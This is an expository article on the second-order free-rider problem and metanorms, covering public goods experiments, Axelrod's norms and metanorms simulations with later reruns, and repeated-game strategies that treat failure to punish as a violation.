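# Who punishes those who do not punish: second-order free-riding and metanorms

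## The problem: punishment is itself a public good

The second-order free-rider problem is a difficulty in explaining how groups enforce their rules. Many norms last because people punish those who break them. Punishers spend time or money, or risk revenge, while everyone who benefits from the norm gains from its enforcement. A person can therefore obey the norm, leave the punishing to others, and do better than those who punish. If enough people do this, the punishing stops, and people tend to stop obeying the norm too.

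When two hundred workers strike for higher pay and three go on working, the three keep their wages and, if the strike succeeds, get the same rise as everyone else. Every striker would like someone to punish them. But a striker who shuns a neighbour or threatens him at the factory gate loses a friend, and may be beaten or charged by the police. A striker who stays at home avoids all this, and one person's absence from the gate hardly weakens the strike. If all the strikers reason this way, nobody confronts the three, and soon a fourth worker goes back in. Yet real strikes often hold. *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) notes that workers keep strikes together by threatening to ostracise or beat up strikebreakers. A theory of norms therefore has to explain why some people enforce them despite these deterrents.

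### The public goods game

Researchers usually study the problem with an experiment called the public goods game. Each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the members, whether or not they paid. *Punish or perish?* (Sigmund, 2007) describes a version in which six players get $10 each and the experimenter triples the fund. Each player gets back 50 cents of every dollar they pay in. If all six pay in everything, each ends with $30. If one of them keeps the $10 while the other five pay in everything, that player ends with $35. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the others do, but if all six keep it, they stay at $10.

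Peer punishment adds a second stage. After seeing what the others paid, a player may spend some of their own money to reduce another player's earnings. The experimenter keeps the fine, so the punisher gains nothing from it directly.

A first-order free rider, or defector, breaks the norm (for example, by not contributing) but shares the benefit of other people's compliance. A second-order free rider obeys the norm but does not punish those who break it. Much of the theory also borrows the biological term "evolutionarily stable" for a strategy that, once common, does better than any rare alternative, so that no alternative can invade. A strategy here is a habit that people inherit or copy from one another, and the models assume that habits with higher payoffs spread.

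### Three types in a group of 21

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. In a group of 21, contributing costs a member 2, net of the member's own share of the return. Each punisher takes 0.5 from each defector, at a cost of 0.2 per defector. The table shows what one member earns from each of the three strategies, given what the other 20 do. It leaves out the return on the other members' contributions, because the member receives that whichever strategy they follow.

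| The other 20 members | Defector | Non-punishing cooperator | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix with *P* punishers and *D* defectors | −0.5 × *P* | −2 | −2 − 0.2 × *D* |
| 20 punishers | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| 18 punishers, 2 defectors | −9 | −2 | −2.4 |
| 10 punishers, 8 non-punishing cooperators, 2 defectors | −5 | −2 | −2.4 |
| 4 punishers, 14 non-punishing cooperators, 2 defectors | −2 | −2 | −2.4 |
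| 2 punishers, 13 non-punishing cooperators, 5 defectors | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 20 defectors | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The punisher earns 0.2 × *D* less than the non-punishing cooperator, however many other punishers there are. The two types earn the same only when there are no defectors.

Sigmund describes what happens when strategies spread according to what they earn. If everyone punishes, a lone defector loses 10 and disappears quickly. A lone cooperator who does not punish earns exactly what the punishers earn, so nothing removes this type, and its share can grow by chance, a process called neutral drift. Whenever a stray defector appears, the punishers pay to punish it and the non-punishing cooperators do not, so the drift favors the non-punishers. In the table, defecting loses money as long as a member faces more than four punishers. With fewer than four, defecting earns the most of the three strategies.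 Defectors then spread at the expense of both kinds of contributor, including the second-order free riders whose growth left too few punishers to deter them.

Punishment is harder to restore once defection has spread. A single punisher among 20 defectors earns −6, while each defector loses only 0.5 to the fine. With these numbers, defection, unlike punishing, is evolutionarily stable.

The table holds the other members' behaviour fixed, but a fine is meant to change it. Suppose one fine of 0.5 is enough to make a defector contribute, and that this contribution is worth 1 to every member. The punisher then spends 0.2 to gain 1, which is worthwhile for someone who is sure that nobody else will punish. But everyone else gains the same 1 without spending anything, so each member does best if another member punishes. A selfish person might therefore punish, but would have good reason to wait first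 to see whether someone else does.

A fourth possible type defects but punishes other defectors. Experimenters have often found that the people who contribute are also the ones who punish, but *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) warns that the usual experimental design can mislead. Players who expect to meet free riders may hold back their own contributions and so look like free riders themselves, even though they would gladly cooperate with people who contributed. The two kinds of free-riding need not occur in the same person.

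### From Olson to Fehr and Gächter

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people will not act to achieve their common interests unless a "selective incentive" rewards those who join in or penalises those who do not. Oliver pointed out that Olson had not explained why anyone who controls a reward or a penalty would use it for this purpose. Other critics had already used this gap to dismiss selective incentives altogether, reasoning that if collective action is always irrational, so is providing the incentives.

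Oliver accepted half of this. Using a selective incentive provides a public good, and so invites free-riding. But the costs and benefits of using one differ from those of the original action, and a person who would not rationally contribute might still rationally punish. In the simplest form of Oliver's model, the incentive is worth using if

E′[*G*(*k*)] − E[*G*(*k*)] > *U*

where *k* is the number of people who cooperate, *G*(*k*) is what the user gains when that many do, *U* is the cost of the incentive, and E′ and E are the expected values with and without it. The user has to ask how much difference the incentive will make to other people's behaviour, and how much their behaviour matters to the user.

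The model also distinguishes rewards from punishments, even when both are worth the same amount, *M*, to the person receiving them. Rewarding all *k* cooperators in a group of *n* costs *M* × *k*, while punishing everyone else costs *M* × (*n* − *k*). In a group of 21 with 19 cooperators, that means 19 rewards or two punishments. Punishment therefore costs less where nearly everyone has to comply, as in a strike or a vaccination programme. But its cost stays low only while it works, and it causes resentment. A person who has been punished may retaliate, which raises *U* for the next punisher. Oliver also expected enforcement to come and go. Where 90% compliance is enough, punishing the last few violators is not worth the cost, so enforcement lapses until there are enough violations to threaten the good.

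The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied the question experimentally in a 1986 paper, *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. Participants could contribute to a system of sanctions as well as to the common good. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 four-person groups of North Americans and reproduced the main findings. The Americans trusted one another more than the Japanese participants had, and cooperated more when there were no sanctions. Yamagishi had also predicted that the two countries would differ in how much people contributed to the sanctions, but found no such difference.

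In a later experiment, *Punishing free riders*, Shinada and Yamagishi (2007) put students in groups of three, gave each 800 yen and asked how much they would give to the other two. The average was about 240 yen with no penalties, about 346 when students knew that they alone could be fined, and about 435 when all three members could be fined. Fear of a fine cannot explain the last increase, since each student faced the same threat as before. Shinada and Yamagishi attribute it to reassurance, because many people will cooperate if they expect others to, and a threat against everyone gives them grounds to expect it. Whoever pays for such a threat therefore makes cooperation safer for the whole group but receives only one member's share of the gain.

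The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2002 that people punish even in one-off encounters, where the argument so far implies they should not. In the experiment, as Sigmund describes it, groups played six rounds of a public goods game without punishment and six with it. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two players met twice. Punishment might reform a defector, but only strangers would benefit. Players still paid to punish, and they mostly punished defectors. Without punishment, contributions began at a little over half the endowment and declined. With punishment, they began near 60% and rose, by Sigmund's account, to almost 100%. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment and attributed it to anger at free riders. In a 2000 paper, they had linked the willingness to punish to a dislike of being the "sucker" and found that players punished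 free riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below those of the cooperators.

*The Puzzle of Human Cooperation*, a published reply to Fehr and Gächter, argued that they had rejected older explanations, such as kinship and reputation, for the wrong reasons, and that the puzzle for evolutionary theory might be imaginary. According to the 2019 review *Punishment*, most studies that report a benefit from punishment prevent the punished player from retaliating, which removes one of the main costs that Oliver had in mind.

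One of the largest single experiments on the question supports Fehr and Gächter on contributions but is much less encouraging about welfare. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, comparing each game with punishment to an otherwise identical game without it. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered average efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully. In the second wave, efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The effect of punishment ranged from a 43% gain in some settings to a 44% loss in others, and the best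 single predictor of the effect was whether players could talk to one another.

Such losses can arise in the example of 21 people. If twenty punishers all fine one defector, they spend 4 in total and the defector loses 10 for withholding a contribution that would have cost 2.

People do pay to punish, at least for small stakes in a laboratory, and the theory has to allow for it. But the experiments do not show that the habit would last, because six rounds give second-order free riders little time to notice that they earn more, and others little time to copy them. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, come closer to testing whether it would. They ran chains of ten-person groups in which each "generation" passed written advice to the next or left some of its members behind to join it. Over the generations, groups came to coordinate on punishing defectors. Participants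 could message one another, the feature that mattered most in the results of Alsobay and colleagues.

### Another layer of punishers

An obvious remedy is to punish the people who fail to punish. Oliver observed that this happens. In workplace charity drives, the organisers reward business leaders with lunches and thanks in the newspaper, and the leaders then use their control over promotions and working conditions to get employees to donate. Oliver called these arrangements incentive chains.

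In theory, though, the remedy appears to move the problem up a level. A stricter type added to the group of 21 would punish defectors and also spend 0.2 on punishing each non-punishing cooperator. This type would earn less than an ordinary punisher whenever there was a non-punishing cooperator to punish. The ordinary punisher, who punishes defectors but not non-punishers, would then be a third-order free rider. A rule against third-order free-riding would create a fourth order, and so on.

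Sigmund adds that when very strict punishers dominate a group, hardly anyone defects, so laxer members rarely reveal that they would not punish. Selection then does not favor the strict over the lax, and the lax can multiply by drift. Strict punishers also fare no better than ordinary ones when they are a small minority among defectors.

The regress may be solvable if higher levels of punishment differ from the first. Shinada and Yamagishi note one argument that they do, which is that the cost of punishing shrinks at each higher level. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had a related hope for "metanorms", which require people to punish those who fail to punish. Other theorists have proposed strategies that treat a failure to punish like any other violation.

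### Coercive commitments

A norm against coercive commitments does not yet exist, but it may face the same difficulty. A coercive commitment is a binding promise to harm another party unless it concedes, made to extract the concession. For instance, a state might bind itself irrevocably to cut off a neighbour's water unless the neighbour gives up territory. If the neighbour believes the promise, giving way may be its best option, so the first to commit has an advantage. In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, though all would be better off waiting. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can get caught in such races, and that committing too soon can end in disaster, for example when two parties have made threats that neither can withdraw. Kokotajlo is particularly concerned with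 advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. A norm against coercive commitments would spare everyone the race, but someone would have to sanction the agents that broke it, probably at some loss to itself and some risk of becoming their next target. An agent could make no threats of its own and still leave the sanctioning to others, so the norm might fail in the way that punishment fails in the group of 21.

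## Axelrod's metanorms game and what happened when it was rerun

Axelrod used computer simulations in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) to test whether a metanorm can sustain a norm. In the norms game, players can punish only those who break the norm. In the metanorms game, they can also punish anyone who sees a violation and does not punish it. The norm held in one of five runs of the norms game and in all five runs of the metanorms game. But the runs were short, and researchers who later repeated the metanorms game with far more computing power found that the norm often collapsed.

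### The norms game

Twenty players take turns deciding whether to defect. For each decision, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, *S*, which is the chance that any given player will see a defection. The player knows *S* before deciding. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 players loses 1. Anyone who sees the defection can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. If the player does not defect, nobody's score changes.

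Two traits make up a player's strategy. Boldness is the amount of risk the player will take, so a player with a boldness of 0.3 defects whenever *S* is below 0.3. Vengefulness, *V*, is the probability that the player punishes a defection they have seen. Each trait can take eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the program assigns the starting values at random.

After every player has had four opportunities, the program adds up the scores and creates a new generation of 20. Players who score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of their strategy, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping during copying. That produces a little over one mutation per generation, enough to bring back strategies that have died out.

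Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each. In two runs the norm collapsed, as players became very bold and almost never punished others. In two more, boldness and vengefulness both ended low. In the fifth, boldness was low and vengefulness high, so the norm held. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. The norm collapsed in almost all of them.

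Boldness falls first. At the start both traits average one half, so a defector can expect to lose 9 × 19 × *S* × 0.5, or 85.5 × *S*, to punishment. This exceeds the gain of 3 whenever *S* is above about 0.035, and bold players lose heavily. Vengefulness falls next, because players who punish the remaining defectors lose 2 each time, while second-order free riders lose nothing. By then defection is rare, but few players would punish it. Once average vengefulness is below about 0.035, a player who defects at every opportunity gains more than punishment takes away, and a single mutation can produce such a player. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, traced one run in which this happened at about the 60th generation, and boldness rose sharply from a low level to 1 and stayed there.

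Punishing usually loses, but it can win when there are few defectors, because selection compares players with one another and a punisher gives up 2 points to take 9 from a rival. In Galan and Izquierdo's example, only two players in a group defect and nobody is vengeful. Either defector would come out ahead of everyone else by punishing the other. With more defectors the advantage disappears, since the punisher loses points for every defector punished, while each defector loses points only for their own punishment.

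### Adding a metanorm

In the metanorms game, a player who sees a defection and does not punish it risks a fine of 9 from each of the other 18 players (everyone except the defector). A player who imposes this fine loses 2. Such fines are called second-order punishment here and metapunishment in much of the literature.

Axelrod made two simplifying assumptions. First, players have the same chance, *S*, of noticing a failure to punish as of seeing the original defection. Second, one trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment, so a player who punishes 80% of the defections they see also punishes 80% of the failures to punish they see.

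The second assumption stops the regress at this level. Third-order free riders would punish defectors but not non-punishers. Nobody in the game punishes that behavior, but no player can behave that way when a single trait governs both kinds of punishment. Anyone who becomes less willing to punish non-punishers also becomes less willing to punish defectors, and can be punished for that. Axelrod warned that without this link the system could unravel, with people giving up second-order punishment first and ordinary punishment later.

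For a player who has just seen a defection, punishing costs 2. Not punishing costs, on average,

9 × 18 × *S* × *V* = 162 × *S* × *V*

where *V* is the average vengefulness of the other players. Punishing is therefore the cheaper choice once *S* × *V* exceeds 2/162, or about 0.012. If the defection had an even chance of being seen, an average vengefulness of 0.025 is enough. If the chance was only 1 in 100, even a group that punishes everything it sees cannot make punishing worthwhile, because the expected fine is 1.62.

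In all five of Axelrod's runs, vengefulness rose, boldness fell close to zero, and the norm was in place after 100 generations. Axelrod cautioned that metanorms "can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough". Players must be vengeful enough at the start to pose a threat to non-punishers. Random starting values, which average one half, easily meet this condition.

### A million generations

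Galan and Izquierdo wrote their own version of the program and ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found. By the end it had usually collapsed; Mahmoud and colleagues put the figure at nearly 70% of runs. The starting values did not affect this long-run result, because mutation can turn any combination of strategies into any other. Axelrod's caveat about starting values therefore applies only to the short run.

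The millionth generation of such a game may not matter, since real societies change their rules and circumstances long before a process like this settles down. Galan and Izquierdo accept that this is sometimes a good objection, but reply that the game does not specify how much real time a generation represents. They add that a short run can show only that metanorms delay a collapse, which hardly needs a simulation, while the claim of interest is that metanorms prevent one.

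They also worked out that two states of the game are evolutionarily stable. In one, boldness is 1 and vengefulness 0, so the norm has collapsed. In the other, vengefulness is 1 and boldness is 4/169, or about 0.024, so players defect only when they are almost certain not to be seen.

The fraction 4/169 follows from the payoffs. If everyone punishes whatever they see, a defector expects 3 − 171 × *S*. Each of the others expects −1 − 2 × *S*, which is the harm from the defection plus the cost of punishing it. Defecting puts a player ahead of the others as long as

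3 − 171 × *S* > −1 − 2 × *S*

which means as long as *S* is below 4/169. A player who cared only about their own score would stop slightly sooner, at 3/171.

The norm holds only precariously because the few remaining defections are the hardest to see. Axelrod's first assumption makes it equally hard to see who let them pass. When boldness is 4/169, a player who does not punish faces an expected fine of about 2.6, averaged over the defections the player sees, while a player who punishes loses 2. If boldness falls below about 0.019, the expected fine drops below 2 and players do better by not punishing. Vengefulness then declines, which lowers the expected fine further, so not punishing becomes the better choice at higher levels of boldness too. Eventually bold players go unpunished and take over.

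Recovery from the collapsed state is much harder. Suppose one fully vengeful player appears in a group where everyone else always defects and never punishes. In each round, this player would lose about 19 points by punishing defectors and 228 by punishing the players who failed to punish them. Each of the others would lose about 59 points from being punished. The vengeful player therefore scores far below the others and leaves no copies.

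### Changing the payoffs

Galan and Izquierdo argued that Axelrod's payoffs made second-order punishment implausibly severe. In a single round, a player could gain 3 by defecting once but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. They cite a remark by Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it. When they made second-order punishment ten times milder, with a fine of 0.9 and a cost of 0.2, and left ordinary punishment unchanged, the norm collapsed quickly and did not return.

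In another test they raised the temptation to defect from 3 to 10. The norm still held in almost every run, although one would expect a stronger temptation to weaken it.

Both results depend on how likely a player is to be caught not punishing. For each set of payoffs, the table gives the boldness at which defecting stops being worthwhile in a fully vengeful group. It also gives the average penalty a player expects, at that level of boldness, for not punishing a defection they see. The penalties are calculated here from the payoffs.

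| Payoffs | Boldness at which defecting stops paying | Expected fine for not punishing | Cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's | 4/169 (0.024) | 2.6 | 2 |
| Second-order punishment ten times milder | 4/169 (0.024) | 0.26 | 2 |
| Temptation of 10 | 11/169 (0.065) | 7.0 | 2 |

With the milder fines, punishing is worthwhile only when *S* × *V* exceeds 0.12, and players in a vengeful group almost never defect when they are that likely to be seen. As a result, the norm no longer holds in any stable state. With the higher temptation, players defect in somewhat more visible situations, so those who fail to punish a defection are more likely to be noticed. Vengefulness stays high because players regularly have a reason to act on it. Galan and Izquierdo report that a smaller penalty for defectors has much the same effect as a larger temptation, for the same reason.

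The effect may be stronger in the simulation than in the equations, because simulated boldness moves in steps of one seventh and cannot settle at 0.024 or 0.065. Players with a boldness of 0 never defect, and the least bold players who do have a boldness of 1/7. In a fully vengeful group, each defection puts such a player about 8 points behind the others when the temptation is 3, but only about 1 point behind when it is 10. Mildly bold players can therefore survive longer and keep defecting when the temptation is higher.

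Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, were unimpressed by the test with milder penalties for not punishing. They wrote that it seems obvious the norm will collapse if punishers and punished both lose less in second-order punishment while the loss from punishing an offender stays the same, because an agent may then lose far more by punishing than by being penalised for not punishing. They are right about the mechanism, but this doesn't defend Axelrod's result, because the milder payoffs are the realistic ones if people are much less angry at bystanders than at offenders. Whether they are is a question for experiments.

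### Drift and the rules of selection

Vengefulness can also decline through neutral drift, like punishment in the group of 21. When boldness is close to zero, whole generations can pass without a defection, so everyone scores 0. If average vengefulness happens to be low when a bold player appears, the norm collapses.

How far it drifts depends on how ties are handled, which Axelrod left unclear. When every player has the same score, the standard deviation is 0, so everyone counts as at least one standard deviation above the average. Galan and Izquierdo therefore gave every player two copies and removed half of the 40 at random. They noted that handling ties differently could change the long-run results significantly. Mahmoud and colleagues instead gave tied players a single copy each, reasoning that nobody had done better than anyone else, and collapses fell from nearly 70% of runs to 13%.

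They illustrate the difference with a group in which nobody is bold and average vengefulness is 0.71. Eleven players have a vengefulness of 1, four have 0.8 and five have 0. After one round of doubling and random removal, seven players have 1, five have 0.8 and eight have 0. The average has dropped to 0.55, although no one has defected or punished. Random removal can just as easily raise the average, but over a million generations a long run of decreases becomes likely.

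The choice of rule also changes the effect of mutation. Each row below summarises 1,000 runs of a million generations.

| Copies when everyone is tied | Chance that a digit flips | Runs ending in collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Two each, then random removal (Galan and Izquierdo) | 1% | Nearly 70% |
| One each (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 1% | 13% |
| One each (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 0.1% | 40% |
| One each (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 0.01% | None |

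Galan and Izquierdo also found that the norm collapsed sooner when they cut the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1%. Mutations produce occasional defectors, and each defection gives selection a chance to raise vengefulness again. With fewer mutations, drift continues for longer without interruption. But under the rule of one copy each, a tied group reproduces itself exactly unless a mutation occurs, so there is almost no drift. That may be why the norm always survived at the lowest rate, but it does not explain why collapses first became more common as the mutation rate fell. In a smaller series of ten runs at each rate, collapses peaked at 80% of runs near a rate of 0.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues do not explain this pattern.

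Galan and Izquierdo also tried three other selection rules, all of which give successful players more copies. In the first, the program repeatedly draws two players at random and copies the one with the higher score. In the second, a player's chance of being copied is proportional to their lead over the lowest scorer. In the third, each player who scores at least the average leaves two copies, and the rest leave none. All three are noisier than Axelrod's rule, so vengefulness can drift further in one generation. Under the first rule, the norm almost always collapsed, and did so quickly.

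Axelrod's theory gives no reason to prefer one of these rules to another, so none of the percentages is a good estimate of how often real norms fail. How the norm fails is a more reliable finding, because both teams found that vengefulness declined while violations were rare and that a bold newcomer then took advantage.

### Separating the two kinds of vengefulness

Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, tested Axelrod's claim that vengefulness towards defectors and vengefulness towards non-punishers have to be linked. They gave each player a third trait, which governed only second-order punishment and could evolve separately. Across 100 runs, the norm was as secure after 1,000 generations as in the linked version, and boldness, vengefulness towards defectors and the number of defections did not differ significantly. Willingness to punish non-punishers was about 40%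 lower than willingness to punish defectors. They concluded that the link is unnecessary and that separate traits reduce the burden of enforcement.

Four years earlier, Galan and Izquierdo had argued the opposite. They thought the norm was unlikely to last without the link, because punishing lowers a player's score, so players who obeyed the norm without enforcing it would do better than those who enforced it. However, they did not run this version. Prietula and Conway did, but only for 1,000 generations. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the linked version takes about 300,000 generations to converge towards collapse at Axelrod's mutation rate, so the norm would probably have looked secure after 1,000 generations with or without the link. Prietula and Conway checked that their results had settled by then, but a game that stays near one state for thousands of generations can still leave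 it later. They also used a different method of copying, in which a new player could take boldness from one successful player and vengefulness from another.

A run of 1,000 generations may also be too short because selection against second-order punishment is extremely weak. When nearly everyone punishes defectors, there are few non-punishers to punish. A trait that selection barely affects would stay near its starting average of one half, and a level about 40% below high vengefulness is not far from that. The lower level might be a stable arrangement in which agents lose less by punishing, as Prietula and Conway believe, or selection might not yet have had time to remove the trait. Only a much longer run with separate traits could show which.

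Separating the traits made a clearer difference when Prietula and Conway divided the players into two unequal groups, a variant that Axelrod had also studied. The strong group had 20 members and the weak group 10. A defection harmed only the other group, and only the other group could punish it. A strong player fined a weak defector 9, but a weak player could fine a strong defector only 3. Players directed second-order punishment at members of their own group who had left an outsider's defection unpunished.

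Without metanorms, both groups defected freely. With metanorms and a single trait, boldness fell, but it did not fall below the midpoint of the scale in either group, which was the test for a norm. With separate traits, the weak group's average boldness dropped to 1.61 on a scale of 0 to 7, while the strong group defected as much as before. The strong group had become more vengeful towards the weak group and did little to discipline its own members. Prietula and Conway describe the result as a norm against *others* defecting. More efficient enforcement protected the strong group from the weak one but did not benefit the weak group.

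### Punishing only what one has seen

In Axelrod's game, a player can punish someone for ignoring a defection without having seen the defection. Mahmoud and colleagues thought this unrealistic, particularly for computer networks in which no participant sees everything. They also objected that the program copies and deletes players by reading their private scores and strategies. They changed both features.

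They began by letting low-scoring players copy others instead of dying out. When players copied the highest scorer, the norm held for 100 rounds but collapsed over a million, because the highest scorer was often someone who had saved points by not punishing others and had not been caught. When players copied a randomly chosen player with an above-average score, the norm lasted in every run of a million rounds.

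Then they required anyone who punished a non-punisher to have seen the original defection, and every run of a million rounds ended in collapse. This is unsurprising given the earlier calculation, because another player now has to see both the defection and the failure to punish it, which lowers the expected fine from 162 × *S* × *V* to 162 × *S*² × *V*. Even in a fully vengeful group, punishing is then worthwhile only if *S* is above one in nine, but at Axelrod's payoffs, defecting in such a group is worthwhile only when *S* is below about one in 42.

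The norm came back when Mahmoud and colleagues replaced copying with learning from experience. Each player kept separate tallies of what they gained or lost by defecting, by punishing and by failing to punish. Players who scored below average then moved each trait by one seventh in the direction the tallies favoured, or occasionally tried a random strategy. The norm held in all runs, even with the restriction on who could punish. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to players changing in small steps, so that one lenient player cannot quickly transform the group.

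Another feature of their learning rule may have helped. When a low-scoring player has neither punished anyone nor paid a fine for not punishing, the player's two tallies are equal, and the rule raises vengefulness even though there is no evidence either way. The rule also raises the boldness of low scorers who have not defected. This keeps some defections occurring, which Galan and Izquierdo had found to protect the norm. The experiment therefore shows that the norm can survive under this form of learning, but not that it will survive under learning in general.

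Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, in *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, changed the size of the penalty as well. Axelrod fined every defector 9, regardless of how often they had defected. Their example is a file-sharing network that blocks members who download files without sharing any. A long block loses the contributions of members who would have reformed after a short one, but a short block may not deter the rest. In their version, players keep a record of one another's recent behaviour and punish frequent defectors more heavily. The larger the penalty, the more the punisher loses too. Players rely on reputation when they meet someone new, and Mahmoud and colleagues report that this makes up for the lack of direct experience.

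Adjustable penalties can affect whether an agent punishes or looks away. If a mild penalty lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 instead of 2, and the fine for not punishing stays at 9, then punishing in Axelrod's original game is worthwhile once *S* × *V* exceeds about 0.003, a quarter of the earlier threshold. But if the fine for not punishing shrinks in the same proportion, the threshold does not change.

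## Strategies that treat failure to punish as a violation

Axelrod stopped the regress by having one trait govern both kinds of punishment. Economists who study repeated games do not assume this, so their players can punish defectors without punishing non-punishers. These economists found that a single rule can still make every level of punishment worthwhile, provided that it also covers failures to enforce it. The rule requires each player to do their part and to punish anyone who has broken the rule, so a player who fails to punish a non-contributor has also broken it.

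### One rule for every level

Suppose the same group of 21 plays round after round with no known end, and everyone sees what everyone else does. Contributing still costs a member 2, and a fine still takes 0.5 from its target and costs the member who imposes it 0.2. The rule requires every member, in each round, to contribute, to fine all the others who broke the rule in the previous round, and to fine nobody else.

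The group is then always in one of two states. In normal play, nobody broke the rule last round, so everyone contributes and nobody pays a fine. In a punishment phase, somebody broke it last round, so everyone contributes and fines the offender. If all members do this, normal play resumes after one round. If one does not, another punishment phase follows, with that member as the target.

Suppose Anna keeps her contribution in round 1, Ben fails to fine Anna in round 2, and Carla fails to fine Ben in round 3. Ben is a second-order free rider and Carla a third-order one, but the other members only need to know who broke the rule in the previous round.

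Whether a member will follow the rule depends on patience. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round, so a member with a δ of 0.9 would give up 0.9 now to gain 1 then. Fining one offender costs 0.2 now. Failing to do so brings a fine of 0.5 from each of the 20 other members in the next round. Fining is therefore the better choice if

0.2 < δ × 20 × 0.5 = 10 × δ

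which is true whenever δ is above 0.02. The level of the offence does not appear in the inequality. Fining Carla costs the same as fining Anna, and so does failing to. The number of offenders does matter, as the table shows.

| State of the group | Most a member can save by breaking the rule | Loss in the next round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 2 (the contribution) | 10 | Above 0.2 |
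| One offender to fine | 2.2 | 10 | Above 0.22 |
| 20 offenders to fine | 6 | 10 | Above 0.6 |

If δ is above 0.6, a member who expects the others to follow the rule from now on does best to follow it too, whatever has happened so far. If a member cannot gain from a single violation at any point, they cannot gain from a series of violations either.

### Why punishments need not grow

Game theorists call a threat credible if the punisher will want to carry it out when the time comes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, pointed out that credibility creates the regress, because punishers must themselves fear punishment if they hold back. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could impose. Earlier proofs that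 used credible threats backed each punishment with a longer one, and they worked only if players cared about the distant future as much as the present.

Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate the problem with a two-player game in which each player can cooperate or attack. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both attack, each gets −1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets −2 and the victim 0, so punishing hurts the punisher more than the target. The theorem covers wasteful arrangements as well as sensible ones. For example, the players might use a public lottery each round to decide whether both should cooperate, with a three-in-four chance, or both should attack. Each then averages 0.5 a round.

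With these payoffs and a δ of 0.95, it takes three rounds of attacks to deter a player from ignoring an instruction to attack. Attacking for three rounds lowers the punisher's own payoff, so the punisher will do it only under threat of a 32-round punishment. But no threat can make anyone carry out the 32 rounds, because doing so would leave a player with a discounted total of about −30, while refusing would always allow the player to get at least 0.

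In their solution, both players respond to any violation by attacking for a fixed number of rounds and then returning to normal play. If either holds back during the punishment, it starts again. In the example, one round of punishment is enough. Holding back gains a player 1 point, whether in normal play or during the punishment, but it also replaces the next round's average of 0.5 with −1, a loss of 1.5 × 0.95, or about 1.43. Since the comparison is the same every time, the punishment never has to grow.

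With three or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to keep everyone else's payoff low at the same time. Fudenberg and Maskin's strategy for this case has the other players punish the offender, then rewards them with a slightly higher payoff. Anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target. This works only if one player can be rewarded without rewarding the rest equally. The theorem fails in their counterexample, where all three players always receive the same payoff. Fines aimed at individuals, like those in the group of 21, avoid this problem.

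Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that players can sustain the same outcomes with one path for normal play and one punishment path for each player as they could with a different punishment for every possible history of violations. A group of 21 therefore needs 22 paths. A player faces the same punishment for any violation, including failing to punish someone else. If a player would gain by resisting their own punishment, restarting it can be enough to deter them. The proof covers strategies without randomisation in games that never end.

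### Why third parties have to punish

It would be simpler for people to punish only those who wrong them personally. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, use an example from Boyd and Lorberbaum to explain why this is unstable. Members of a group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. Most members play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. A few play a more lenient version, retaliating only after two defections in a row. As long as everyone cooperates, both strategies produce the same behavior.

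Then a newcomer arrives who defects in the first round and plays tit for tat after that. The tit-for-tat players retaliate, which starts a cycle of alternating defections in which they earn 0 and 5 in turn. The lenient players overlook the first defection and earn 3 in every later round. With these payoffs, lenient players earn more overall whenever δ is above two thirds. They are second-order free riders, and if others copy them, the group loses its defence against defectors.

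Bendor and Swistak proved that the problem arises in every repeated two-person game of any strategic interest, if the future matters enough. A strategy that does not randomise and responds only to how a partner has treated the player is not guaranteed to survive under every process by which more successful strategies spread. To have that guarantee, a non-randomising strategy must take account of how people treat third parties.

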